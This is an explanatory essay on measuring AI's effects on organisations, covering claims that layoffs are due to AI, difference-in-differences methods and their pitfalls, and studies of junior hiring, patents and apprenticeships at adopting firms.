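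Meta's cuts could also be due to AI even if AI hasn't taken over anyone's work. An article on interest.co.nz distinguishes layoffs that happen because AI has made staff more productive from layoffs that pay for AI. Meta was reportedly planning to lay off up to 20% of its workforce while committing $600 billion to data centres and AI researchers. Such a company can truthfully say it cut jobs because of AI, and it has changed where its resources go. But it cut the jobs to fund an investment in AI's future, not because it had adopted a tool that replaced the staff.

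Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years, along with financial reports and millions of employee reviews. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma reports that announcements of AI investments and AI layoffs became more frequent together. Some companies cut staff first, to free up money for AI. The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, so if managers hoped to impress investors, they didn't reliably succeed.

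The study found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and their firms' productivity, so a chief executive's confidence is poor evidence that AI is working. Employees' feelings about AI did correlate with productivity. Ma concludes that AI layoffs frighten the remaining staff, which cancels out the gains. Alternatively, staff at badly run firms may dislike the AI along with everything else about the firm. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that reviewers on the review site Glassdoor who criticised AI gave senior management 1.9 out of 5, while those who praised it gave 4.0.

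Other pressures lead employers to play down AI's role. Just over half of the comments about AI on Glassdoor in 2026 were negative, so a company that attributes its layoffs to AI may find it harder to recruit. Customers may also object, for example if patients learn that software has replaced nurses. At Montefiore, a new contract required management to meet with the union if it replaced workers with AI, which gave the hospital a reason to deny that AI was responsible and the union a reason to claim it was.

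Companies can give very different answers on official forms than in press releases. Since March 2025, New York State's mandatory mass-layoff notice has included a box for employers to tick if automation contributed to the layoff. Employers filed hundreds of notices in the first few months, and none ticked the box. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, or companies may be more careful on a government form than in front of investors.

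Regulators have punished some false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had misled people about their use of AI. A regulator can check whether a firm has the software it advertises, but it would be much harder to prove that a company that does use AI would have cut the same jobs without it. The threat of a fine therefore probably does little to deter false claims about what AI caused.

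### When an insider's word counts for more

Despite these problems, insiders know things that no dataset records, such as which options they considered, which they rejected and what decided the matter. A vacancy left unfilled because of AI looks the same in payroll data as one left unfilled because orders were weak, but the manager who left it unfilled knows the reason. Yotzov and colleagues defend surveys of executives on similar grounds, arguing that knowledge of how AI will affect firms is scattered among the people who run them and that no outside forecaster has all of it.

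However, insiders know their own reasons better than they know what would have happened without AI. The director of the tax office may sincerely remember closing branches because the software made them unnecessary, without realising that the treasury would have forced the closures a few months later anyway.

A claim that AI mattered is stronger evidence the less likely the institution would have been to make it if AI had not mattered. A press release crediting AI is weak evidence, because a company with ordinary cuts to explain might have issued the same one. Praise for a targeting system is also weak evidence when it comes from a general asking for money to buy more of it. If Montefiore had said that AI replaced its nurses, this would have been much stronger evidence, because Montefiore would have been admitting it against its own interest. Its denial is weak evidence, because it had reason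 to deny the replacement whether or not it happened.

Detail helps too, because it gives outsiders something to check. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) remarks that a plan looks a lot like cost cutting if it doesn't specify which work it will redesign. Private statements are usually more reliable than public ones because nobody wrote them for investors. But a manager who championed a tool may exaggerate its success even in an internal memo.

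A reason recorded before a decision can't have been invented afterwards to excuse it. Suppose a bank's board records in its March minutes that it will close a call centre if its new chatbot can resolve 40% of calls by September, and keep the centre open otherwise. The chatbot reaches 45%, and the bank closes the centre. The minutes are unusually good evidence because they record what the board meant to do if the chatbot failed, which a press release would leave out. They could still be misleading if profits fell so far over the summer that the bank would have closed the centre anyway.

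## How does difference-in-differences estimate the effect of adoption?

An executive who says that AI caused a change is guessing what the institution would have done without it. Difference-in-differences instead estimates this from the record of institutions that did not adopt AI. *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practitioners by Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), traces the method to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s. It is now the most common way to estimate causal effects in the social sciences, and almost a quarter of the National Bureau of Economic Research's empirical working papers in 2018 mentioned it.

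### Two groups and two periods

The simplest version needs only four averages:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Baker and colleagues demonstrate it with Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2014, 22 states opened Medicaid to more adults, and others had still not done so by 2019. The table shows deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64, with slight mismatches due to rounding:

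| | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that expanded Medicaid | 322.7 | 326.5 | +3.7 |
| States that did not | 376.4 | 382.7 | +6.3 |
| Difference | −53.7 | −56.2 | −2.6 |

Mortality rose in both groups, but by 2.6 fewer deaths where Medicaid expanded when populous counties get more weight. When every county counts equally, it rose by 0.1 more deaths where Medicaid expanded. The first estimate is for the average adult and the second is for the average county, so both can be right. Researchers studying AI must similarly choose whether to count every company equally or give more weight to companies with more employees.

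The subtraction gives the average effect on adopters if two assumptions hold. Call the period before adoption 1 and the period after it 2. The missing quantity is E[Y₂(0) | adopted], or what adopters would have done in period 2 without AI. The parallel trends assumption says that, without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | adopted] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | did not adopt]

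Moving one term to the other side gives an expression for the missing quantity:

E[Y₂(0) | adopted] = E[Y₁(0) | adopted] + E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | did not adopt]

The last term is simply the change among non-adopters, since they had no AI in either period. That leaves Y₁(0), or how the adopters would have behaved in period 1 if they had never been going to adopt. The second assumption, no anticipation, says that this is how they did behave. The counterfactual is therefore the adopters' starting point plus the non-adopters' change, and subtracting it from what the adopters did gives the average effect on them:

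ATT = E[Y₂ − Y₁ | adopted] − E[Y₂ − Y₁ | did not adopt]

For the invented companies in the first section, the counterfactual share of the budget for new business is 20 + 8 = 28%, compared with the 32% that adopters actually reached.

Parallel trends can hold even if adopters have always been larger or richer, because the subtraction removes any constant gap. The assumption fails if whatever led institutions to adopt also changes their later path. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, cites the economist Ashenfelter's 1978 observation that the earnings of people who joined job-training programmes had fallen just before they enrolled. If some would have recovered anyway, a simple comparison counts their recovery as an effect of the training. Similarly, if companies buy AI after an unusually bad year, their return to normal will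 look like an effect of AI.

The estimate also depends on whether the researcher measures growth in points or percentages. Both groups of invented companies would have gained 8 points without AI. If a researcher assumed instead that they would have grown by the same percentage, the non-adopters' 80% growth, from 10 to 18, would imply that the adopters should have reached 36. The researcher would then conclude that AI had lowered the adopters' share by 4 points. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that trends that are parallel in levels generally aren't parallel in logarithms, so a researcher needs a reason for choosing one or the other.

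The parallel trends assumption is more believable when researchers make it only for similar institutions, such as banks of the same size. They can use the changes at similar non-adopters to predict how each adopter would have changed without AI, give more weight to the non-adopters that most resemble adopters, or do both. Doing both is "doubly robust", meaning it works if either of the two statistical models is right. Researchers should match institutions on characteristics measured before adoption. If AI led banks to hire data analysts, for example, comparing only banks with the same number of analysts after adoption would remove part of the effect.

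### When institutions adopt at different dates

Few institutions adopt AI in the same month. For years, economists handled staggered adoption with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

outcome = institution effect + period effect + β × (1 if the institution has adopted, otherwise 0) + error

The institution effect absorbs permanent differences between institutions, and the period effect absorbs shocks common to all of them. With two groups and two periods, β equals the difference-in-differences estimate. But β can be badly wrong when there are several adoption dates, because the regression also uses earlier adopters as a comparison group for later ones.

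Suppose that two companies would each have spent 10% of their budgets on new business in every year without AI. One adopts in year 2 and the other in year 3:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Later adopter | 10 | 10 | 12 |

AI raises the early adopter's share by 2 points at first and by 6 points a year later. It raises the later adopter's share by 2 points at once. Between years 2 and 3, the later adopter gains 2 points while the early adopter gains 4, so comparing them gives an estimate of 2 − 4 = −2 points, even though every effect is positive. The comparison subtracts the growth in the early adopter's effect as if it were an ordinary market trend.

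Economists call this a "forbidden comparison". *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) shows that in a design like this one, β is the simple average of two comparisons. The valid comparison, between years 1 and 2, gives +2, and the forbidden one gives −2, so the regression estimate is zero. If the early adopter's effect had grown to 8 instead of 6, the estimate would have been −1.

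The fault most distorts the effects that matter most for strategy. The regression in effect gives some institutions' effects a negative weight, and *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that these are most likely to belong to early adopters late in the data, which is also where lasting changes of strategy would appear. Estimating a separate effect for each year since adoption works if the effect follows the same path whenever an institution adopts. This is hard to believe with AI, because a company that adopted in 2023 started with a much weaker tool than one that adopted in 2026.

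Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) argues that negative weights don't necessarily disqualify an estimate, since parallel trends is only an approximation. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) cites a large re-analysis of political science papers in which newer methods rarely overturned the old conclusions and were usually much less precise. Baker and colleagues accept that the two methods may give similar results when many institutions never adopt or when effects barely change over time. But they argue that researchers can only find out by running both, and then have little reason not to report the sounder one. Their argument seems particularly strong for AI, because adoption is spreading and the tools keep changing.

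### Better comparisons

The newer methods all avoid using institutions that already have AI as a comparison group. The economists Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each group of institutions that adopted at the same date, g, in each later period, t:

ATT(g, t) = average change from g − 1 to t among group g − average change from g − 1 to t among institutions without AI at t

The comparison group can be the institutions that never adopt or all those that have not adopted yet. The researcher then averages the separate effects with explicit weights, for example in proportion to the number of adopters. In the example above, this method correctly finds an effect of 2 for the early adopter in year 2. It gives no estimate for year 3, because by then both companies have adopted AI. If a third company stayed at 10 and never adopted, the method would also find the true effects of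 6 and 2 in year 3.

In a stacked design, the researcher builds a small dataset for each adoption date, containing the institutions that adopted then and others that had not yet adopted. The researcher then combines these datasets in one regression. This also avoids forbidden comparisons, but the regression partly determines the weight each adoption date gets, and those weights may not suit the question.

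Imputation first fits the institution and period effects only to observations without AI, from institutions that never adopt it or have not yet done so. The researcher uses these effects to predict what each adopter would have done without AI, then subtracts the prediction from what it did. Imputation uses all the periods before adoption as a baseline, whereas Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses only the last one. The longer baseline often gives more precise estimates, but it requires parallel trends over a longer time. Suppose adopters were already pulling ahead by 1 point a year for reasons unrelated to AI, and the data cover four years before adoption. The estimate for the first year of adoption would be off by 1 point with the last-year baseline and by 2.5 points with the four-year average.

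Choosing the comparison group takes some knowledge of the institutions. Companies that still have no AI in 2026 may be unusual, perhaps because they are failing or because a regulator forbids them to use it. Companies that will adopt next year are probably more similar to adopters, but they may have delayed because of how their business was going. If every institution eventually adopts, the analysis has to stop when the last group adopts.

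Some researchers match each adopter with a similar non-adopter and then run the old regression on the pairs. Simulations in *Post-Matching Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimation* (2026) show that this can still give biased estimates when adoption is staggered. The usual standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an estimate, can also be too large or too small because they ignore the matching step.

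### Event studies and earlier trends

An event study estimates the gap between adopters and non-adopters in each period before and after adoption, usually relative to the gap in the last period before adoption. The estimates after adoption show whether the effect grows or fades. The estimates before adoption should be close to zero if the two groups were moving in parallel.

The later points on the graph are harder to interpret because fewer institutions contribute to them. If the data end in 2026, only companies that adopted by 2023 can be observed three years after adoption. If these early adopters benefited more than others, the average effect will seem to grow even if no company's effect grew. Researchers can check for this by following the same group of adopters throughout.

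Parallel trends before adoption are reassuring, but they don't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel without adoption. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from the economists Kahn-Lang and Lang. Boys and girls grow at about the same rate until the age of 13, when their heights diverge. Jewish boys have their bar mitzvahs at 13, but bar mitzvahs don't cause the divergence. Similarly, two groups of companies could follow parallel trends until a recession affects one more than the other.

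In a small sample, the test for earlier trends can also miss a trend that was there all along. Suppose AI has no effect, but adopters were already drifting away from non-adopters at a steady rate, and the test would detect this drift only half of the time. If the estimates before and after adoption are equally precise, the same drift will produce a "significant" effect of AI half of the time, not the 5% of the time that the researcher expects. In simulations based on papers in three leading economics journals, Roth found that trends the usual tests would miss half of the time often produced errors as large as the estimated effects. Publishing only the studies that pass such a test can make the errors worse, because it selects the samples in which chance hid the drift.

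The Medicaid data show that passing the test can mean little. None of the differences before 2014 was statistically significant, but they averaged about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, larger than all but one of the estimated effects after 2014.

### How far could the trends have diverged?

Instead of asking whether parallel trends holds exactly, the economists Rambachan and Roth ask how badly it would have to fail to overturn a result. Their main approach uses the largest shift between the two groups from one period to the next before adoption. It then assumes that any shift after adoption, apart from the effect of AI, is at most M times as large. In the first period after adoption, the effect therefore lies within

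estimate ± M × (largest earlier shift)

As *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) notes, setting M = 0 assumes exactly parallel trends. Setting M = 1 allows the later departure from parallel trends to be as large as the largest earlier one. For Medicaid, the estimate was −2.6 and the largest earlier departure was about 4, so with M = 1 the effect in 2014 could be anywhere from −6.6 to 1.4. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to −11.1 to 5.1, so we can't tell from the data whether the expansion saved lives in its first year.

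The value of M at which a conclusion fails is its breakdown value. If an AI study estimates an effect of 4 points and the largest earlier shift was 1 point, the breakdown value is 4 before allowing for sampling error. Breakdown values in real studies can be much lower. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports 0.30 for the number of daily comments on Reddit and 0.50 for the number of people writing them. A departure from parallel trends half as large as the largest earlier one would leave neither effect statistically significant.

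The range widens over time because a new departure can add to the old ones each year. After h periods, the margin is h × M × (largest earlier shift). In the AI example with M = 1, an estimate of 4 points in the first year means the effect lies between 3 and 5. If the estimate is still 4 in the third year, the effect lies between 1 and 7. A change of strategy has to last, so researchers need the later estimates, which are the least certain.

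The largest earlier shift may be a poor benchmark for 2025 if it comes from the pandemic year of 2020. *Beyond Pretrends* therefore generalises the approach to let researchers give some earlier periods more weight than others. Rambachan and Roth also offer a version for groups that were already drifting apart steadily. As *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains, M = 0 in that version means the old trend would have continued in a straight line, and larger values allow it to bend.

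### Acting before the tool arrives

These bounds still assume no anticipation. Fenaroli extends them to cases where adopters act early, using the equation

ATT = difference-in-differences estimate + anticipation effect − departure from parallel trends

The anticipation effect is how much the prospect of adoption had already changed the outcome in the last period before adoption. Suppose a bank cuts 3% of its branch staff because it expects to install a chatbot, then another 5% of the original number once the chatbot works. If staffing would otherwise have stayed the same, the usual estimate is −5, because the baseline already includes the first cut. The true effect is −5 + (−3) = −8. Anticipation can also make an effect look too large. If a company postpones projects until its new tool arrives, the backlog it then clears will look like extra output.

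An event study can't distinguish anticipation from a departure from parallel trends, because both appear as a gap before adoption. In the bank example, staffing falls by 3 points relative to other banks just before adoption. With M = 1 and no anticipation allowed, the effect lies between −8 and −2. If the bank's records of when and why managers acted suggest that between 2 and 3 points of the early fall were due to anticipation, the range narrows to between −8 and −6.

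The date of an announcement can help when there are no such records. Fenaroli studies the addition of prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The coverage became law in December 2003 but did not start until January 2006. Nobody could have anticipated it before the announcement, so gaps from the years before it measure departures from parallel trends. Fenaroli uses them to judge how much of the later gap was due to anticipation. Allowing for anticipation made the estimated rise in drug spending less robust, but the finding still held with M = 1. A researcher could do the same with a company that announced its AI programme well before introducing it, if the announcement came as a surprise.

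### Comparing departments and degrees of use

Sometimes everything at adopting institutions is changing at once. A triple difference uses a part of the institution that the tool shouldn't affect as a further comparison. Suppose some banks adopt AI for customer service but not for their legal departments, and the number of posts changes as follows:

| | Customer service | Legal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
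| Adopting banks | −12% | −5% | −7 |
| Other banks | −4% | −2% | −2 |

The ordinary estimate for customer service is −12 − (−4) = −8. But adopters also cut their legal departments more than other banks did, perhaps because they were saving money everywhere. The triple difference compares how the gap between customer service and legal changed in each group: −7 − (−2) = −5. It assumes that, without AI, this gap would have changed equally in both groups, but the groups themselves don't have to follow parallel trends.

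*Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Caron, 2026) reports that more than one in twenty papers in top economics journals in 2025 used the triple difference design. The design has a weakness for studying strategy, because a new strategy usually affects the whole institution. If the adopting banks spent their savings from customer service on hiring more lawyers, AI changed the legal department too. Caron shows that the triple difference then measures only how much more AI affected one department than the other. If AI cut customer service by 5% but enlarged legal by 2%, the difference would be −7 percentage points. If it cut both by 5%, the difference would be zero, and the results would not show the bank's largest change.

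Institutions also vary in how much they use a tool. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs*, explain how to handle this. Under ordinary parallel trends, researchers can compare heavy users with non-users, and light users with non-users. Suppose they find an effect of 6 points where half of the staff use AI and 1 point where a tenth do. The light users might not gain another 5 points by using AI as much as the heavy users, who may use it more because it suits their work better. To conclude that they would, researchers must also assume that both groups would have responded in the same way to the same amount of use.

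### When few institutions adopt

A study needs enough adopting institutions, however many people work for them. Four banks that adopt AI count as only four adopters, even if the data cover 40,000 employees, because one new chief executive can affect everyone at a bank. Researchers therefore usually "cluster" their standard errors by institution to account for colleagues' outcomes moving together.

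When there are few adopters, the usual clustered standard errors make chance findings look significant too often. Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues (2026) found in *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method has this problem at least as much as older methods. Their simulations suggest that a jackknife, which repeats the analysis leaving out one cluster at a time, makes the inference much more reliable. Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025) also found in *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* that four newer methods tended to perform poorly with few clusters.

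Adding more non-adopters doesn't reliably help. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) simulated studies with two to four treated clusters and found that serious errors could remain even with 200 clusters in total. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) points out that when there is only one adopter, the existing tests rely on assumptions that can be strong in practice. Synthetic control may then be a better choice.

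Before starting, a researcher can work out the smallest effect the study is likely to detect. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to reach that threshold, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest detectable effect is therefore about 2.8 standard errors.

Suppose that the share of budgets going to new business changes by different amounts at different companies, with a standard deviation of 6 points. With 4 adopters and 100 non-adopters, the standard error is

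6 × √(1/4 + 1/100) ≈ 3.1

The smallest detectable effect is then about 8.6 points. With 10,000 non-adopters, it would still be 8.4. With 22 adopters and 100 non-adopters, it would fall to about 4 points, the true effect in the invented example. The figure for the smallest study is optimistic, because the rule of 2.8 assumes reliable standard errors.

If the study with 4 adopters estimates an effect of 1 point, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 7, so it would be wrong to report that AI had no effect on strategy. An estimate would have to be at least 6 points to be significant, so if the true effect is 4 points, any significant positive estimate will overstate it by at least 50%.

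### Strategic decisions that break the assumptions

The most serious problem arises when an institution times its adoption to fit a reorganisation it has already planned, like the bank in the first section that bought a chatbot because it was closing branches. Suppose that several such banks close 10% of their branches and install their chatbots in 2025. Their earlier trends are flat, and the event study shows a sharp drop at adoption. If the largest earlier shift was 1 point, the breakdown value is 10. The result looks extremely robust, but the chatbots caused none of the closures. Rambachan and Roth's bounds use the size of past departures from parallel trends to limit later ones, and this departure first occurs in the year of adoption. Better standard errors would not reveal the mistake either, but a dated plan for the closures might.

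Most methods for staggered adoption assume that an institution keeps a tool once it adopts it, but some institutions stop. Excluding them would leave mainly the successes. One solution is to count every institution as an adopter from the date it first adopted, which gives the average effect of starting to use AI, including for those that soon stopped. Another is to group institutions by their full history of use, but the groups soon become tiny. If nobody has AI in the first period, there are 4 possible histories over three periods and 1,024 over eleven. Baker and colleagues describe methods that avoid this problem by assuming that past use doesn't affect later outcomes. That might be reasonable for the time it takes to write an email, but not for strategy, since the branches a bank closed after adopting a chatbot stay closed if it cancels the chatbot.

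Finally, adoption can bias the estimate by affecting competitors in the comparison group. Suppose AI leads adopters to move 4% of their budgets into new business, and their rivals move 3% to keep up. The estimated effect is only 1 point, although AI changed what both groups did. The estimate can also be too large. If AI helps adopters raise their sales by 4% and their rivals lose 4% as a result, the estimated effect is 8 points, twice the true gain to adopters.

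Researchers can sometimes deal with this by comparing whole markets. *Efficient difference-in-differences estimation under partial interference with incremental propensity score policies* (2026) lets each unit's outcome depend on which others in its cluster adopt, provided separate clusters don't affect one another. This could work for estate agents in different towns. It would be harder for national banks, which all compete, and hardest for rival armed forces, since each may change its plans in response to what the other has bought.

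## What have comparisons of adopting and non-adopting companies found?

Most studies that compare companies with and without AI measure jobs, because employment data are easier to get than data on strategy. A lasting change in staffing can still reflect a strategic choice. A few studies look at patents, training or prices, which reflect a company's aims more directly.

### Fewer junior staff at American adopters

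The most detailed study of junior jobs, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025; last revised May 2026), examines whether firms that adopt generative AI employ fewer junior staff. Its data come from Revelio Labs, which compiles LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, and cover 281,111 American firms and about 65 million workers from 2015 to early 2025.

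A firm counted as an adopter if it had posted at least one job advertisement for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work. Of nearly 199 million advertisements, 603,152 contained a relevant keyword, and a language model identified 131,845 of these as advertisements for integrators. The 10,433 adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but 16% of employment. Workers' own profiles support this measure. By late 2024, the share of job descriptions mentioning generative AI had risen by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

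Junior employment followed parallel trends at adopting and non-adopting companies from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters for years and continued to do so.

A triple difference comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm also gives a fall of about 9% after six quarters. It allows separate trends for juniors and seniors in each industry, so a slump in technology companies that hurt juniors most would not by itself explain the result. Its weakest assumption is that nothing else after 2022 affected juniors at adopters differently from juniors at other firms in the same industry. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested one possible factor, rising interest rates, and found no sign that adopters were especially sensitive to them.

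Both estimates treat a firm as an adopter from the start of 2023, even if it posted its first advertisement in 2025. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first advertisement before 2023, so roughly 500, or one in twenty of the eventual adopters, had done so by the end of 2022. Junior employment at the eventual adopters therefore began to fall before most of them had adopted AI by the study's own measure.

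To deal with this, Hosseini and Lichtinger also ran a staggered event study that dates each firm's adoption from its first advertisement. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after that date and is 8% lower after eight quarters. There is no significant gap in the eight quarters before adoption. But the data end in early 2025, so the eight-quarter figure rests on the small minority of firms that had adopted by early 2023.

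The 8% and 9% figures are hard to reconcile. By mid-2024, when the gap had reached 9%, most eventual adopters had posted their first advertisement within the past year or had not posted one yet. If the fall starts two quarters after the advertisement and takes two years to reach 8%, the average fall across all these firms should have been much smaller than 9%. Perhaps firms started using AI well before they advertised for an integrator, or cut hiring because they expected AI to improve. Some other shock may also have hit this kind of firm in early 2023. Any of these should have opened a gap at late adopters before they advertised. The event study found no significant gap before the advertisement, but it could have missed a real one.

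Hosseini and Lichtinger favour an explanation based on firms' expectations. They suggest that the release of ChatGPT convinced firms that AI would soon do much junior work, and that firms stopped hiring because this was cheaper than laying people off later. Mentions of AI on earnings calls had tripled by the second quarter of 2023, which fits this explanation, but they couldn't test it directly with their data. If they are right, the prospect of AI changed these firms' plans before adoption did. The fall in hiring could also be temporary if the firms overestimated what AI could do.

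The fall in junior employment came from reduced hiring. From 2023, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80% by comparing it with an average of 5.06 junior hires a quarter. That average appears to cover all the firms in the sample, most of them much smaller than the adopters. The average adopter hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop was closer to 25% of its junior hiring. The lower figure also fits better with the fall in employment. A net loss of about three juniors a quarter adds up to 18 over six quarters, or about 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

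The kinds of jobs that shrank suggest that AI contributed to the fall in junior employment. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at adopters fell by about 7% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. Adopters had been expanding those occupations unusually fast until then, so part of the fall may be a correction. But they had expanded senior jobs in exposed occupations at a similar pace, and those kept growing. Adopters also removed exposed tasks from their junior job advertisements more than other firms did, though the difference was only marginally significant.

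A different mix of staff is a change in resources and structure, which falls between buying a tool and changing goals. It would be a change of strategy if the firms had decided to stop training their own beginners and rely on experienced recruits. About two years of low hiring is not enough to tell whether they made that decision or only paused hiring.

### More junior staff at small firms that spend heavily

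*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) also used Revelio's employment data but found what looks like the opposite. It matched that data to payment records from Ramp. Kharazian and Stevens work at Ramp, and Simon works at Revelio. Of the 21,559 firms in the study, 5,633 adopted AI, which the study defined as spending at least $100 a month on it for three consecutive months.

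The study split the adopters by their spending per employee in those first three months. The top third averaged about $34 a month per employee, and the rest less than $3. The study compared each group with firms that had not yet adopted but would later do so and spend at a similar level. Over the two years after adoption, heavy spenders had on average 10.2% more staff than the comparison firms and 12.0% more entry-level staff. Light spenders showed no significant change in either.

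The heavy spenders' advantage grew from 2% after three months to about 7% after six months and 32% after eighteen. Kharazian and colleagues think that firms need time to learn how to use AI well. But a start-up that has just raised money would show the same pattern, since it might buy AI tools in the first month and spend the next two years hiring. Venture capital backed 34% of the adopters and only 10% of the firms that never adopted. Comparing adopters with later adopters helps only if the later ones would have grown equally fast over the same months, and this is the study's weakest assumption. Among heavy spenders, 3 of the 11 estimates for the months before adoption were significantly different from zero.

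The way the study sorts firms could also favour growing ones, because it divides spending after adoption by the number of staff before adoption. If a firm with 20 employees hires another 10 and buys everyone a $20 subscription, it spends $30 per original employee, although each subscription costs only $20. This probably explains little of the result, because headcount had risen by only 2% by the third month. However, a firm that buys tools in advance for the staff it plans to hire would cause the same problem.

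On the ladder, faster growth is more a change in the scale of resources than in their direction. Heavy spenders expanded sales, administration, engineering and customer service together, as firms often do when they pursue the same plan with more money. The clearest sign of a change in direction is the 1.1 percentage point rise in the entry-level share of their staff.

Both studies can be right, because they compare very different firms:

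| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Kharazian and colleagues (heavy spenders) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10,433 | 1,664 |
| Average number of staff | 546 | 27 |
| Sign of adoption | Advertisement for an AI integrator | Three months of spending on AI |
| Comparison group | Firms with no such advertisement by March 2025 | Future heavy spenders that had not adopted yet |
| End of data | Early 2025 | February 2026 |
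| Effect on junior staff | 9% fewer after six quarters | 12% more on average over two years |

The average heavy spender had about ten entry-level employees before it adopted AI, so a 12% rise is roughly one more person. In the other study, a 9% fall at an average adopter is about 20 fewer entry-level employees. Large firms could be reducing their entry-level staff while small software companies hire more.

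The light spenders, which averaged 193 staff, are a better match for the adopters that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied. Entry-level employment at the light spenders fell by an average of 1.7% over two years, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5% to +2%. This interval excludes an average fall of 9%, but it is compatible with both no effect and the gradual decline in the staggered event study. In that study, employment stayed flat for two quarters and then declined steadily to 8% below the comparison group after eight, which is an average fall of only about 3% over the two years.

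The two definitions of adoption also overlap only partly. A firm with 27 employees and a few AI subscriptions may never advertise for an integrator, so Hosseini and Lichtinger would count it as a non-adopter. If AI helps such firms hire more juniors, junior employment rises in the comparison group, which makes the fall at adopters look larger.

### Patents and apprentices

*AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, uses patents to examine what companies try to do, not just whom they employ. It covers 2,600 listed American companies outside finance that filed at least one patent between 2011 and 2021. Records of installed software showed that 518 of them had adopted AI, starting in 2016. The products were mostly tools for building machine-learning models, such as TensorFlow, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet.

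Acharya and colleagues used a stacked design to compare adopters with companies that had not yet adopted or never did. They found that adopters filed 19.1% more patents three years after adoption, an estimate that could include only adopters from 2018 or earlier. Adopters also spent more on research and employed more inventors.

A rise in research spending is a shift of resources, and the kinds of patents companies produce could show whether they also changed direction. Acharya and colleagues call a patent exploitative if at least 80% of the patents it cites are the company's own or were cited in its recent patents. They call it explorative if at least 80% are outside that group. Three years after adoption, exploitative patents were up 17% and explorative ones 21%, though only the exploitative increase appeared clearly in the event study. The companies did more research, but there is little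 sign that they abandoned old fields for new ones.

Acharya and colleagues raise the most serious objection, that a shift to a more innovation-oriented strategy may have led a company to buy AI, rather than the reverse. They try to address this by using companies' ties in 2010 to universities strong in AI research as an instrument. Those ties made later adoption more likely, and the results held. But companies that recruit from such universities may also get better engineers, who would file more patents with or without AI. The study controls for ties to the ten top-ranked universities, which removes only part of this concern.

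Muehlemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training*, compared German workplaces that adopted AI and kept it with workplaces that never had it. He used a survey of about 3,000 workplaces a year from 2019 to 2023, in which workplaces reported whether they used AI in their production, work or business processes. Among workplaces that trained apprentices, adopters took on 14% more new apprentices. He found no significant change in whether workplaces trained apprentices at all, or in overall hiring and departures.

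German apprenticeships last between two and three and a half years, so taking on more apprentices commits an employer for longer than an ordinary hire does. The result is therefore more likely to reflect a change of strategy than most employment figures are. The result also suggests that the effect of AI on beginners depends on national institutions, because German employers pay apprentices low wages and the state funds their schooling. However, most of the AI in this study was older than the tools that American firms adopted after 2022.

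The 14% figure also leaves out two groups that could lower it. A workplace that stops taking apprentices drops out of the calculation instead of counting as a fall to zero. Muehlemann's estimates of the chance of training any apprentices drifted down after adoption, though not significantly. He also had to exclude workplaces that stopped using AI, because his method assumes adopters keep it. In 2023 alone, almost 10% of large employers in the survey stopped using it. Muehlemann doesn't interpret his results as strictly causal, since a new chief executive might favour both technology and training.

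### New tasks but the same hours in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys about chatbot use to Danish administrative records of pay and hours. Most employers in the exposed occupations it studied had introduced chatbot initiatives, but its difference-in-differences estimates of the effect on earnings and hours were precise and close to zero, both for workers and for whole workplaces.

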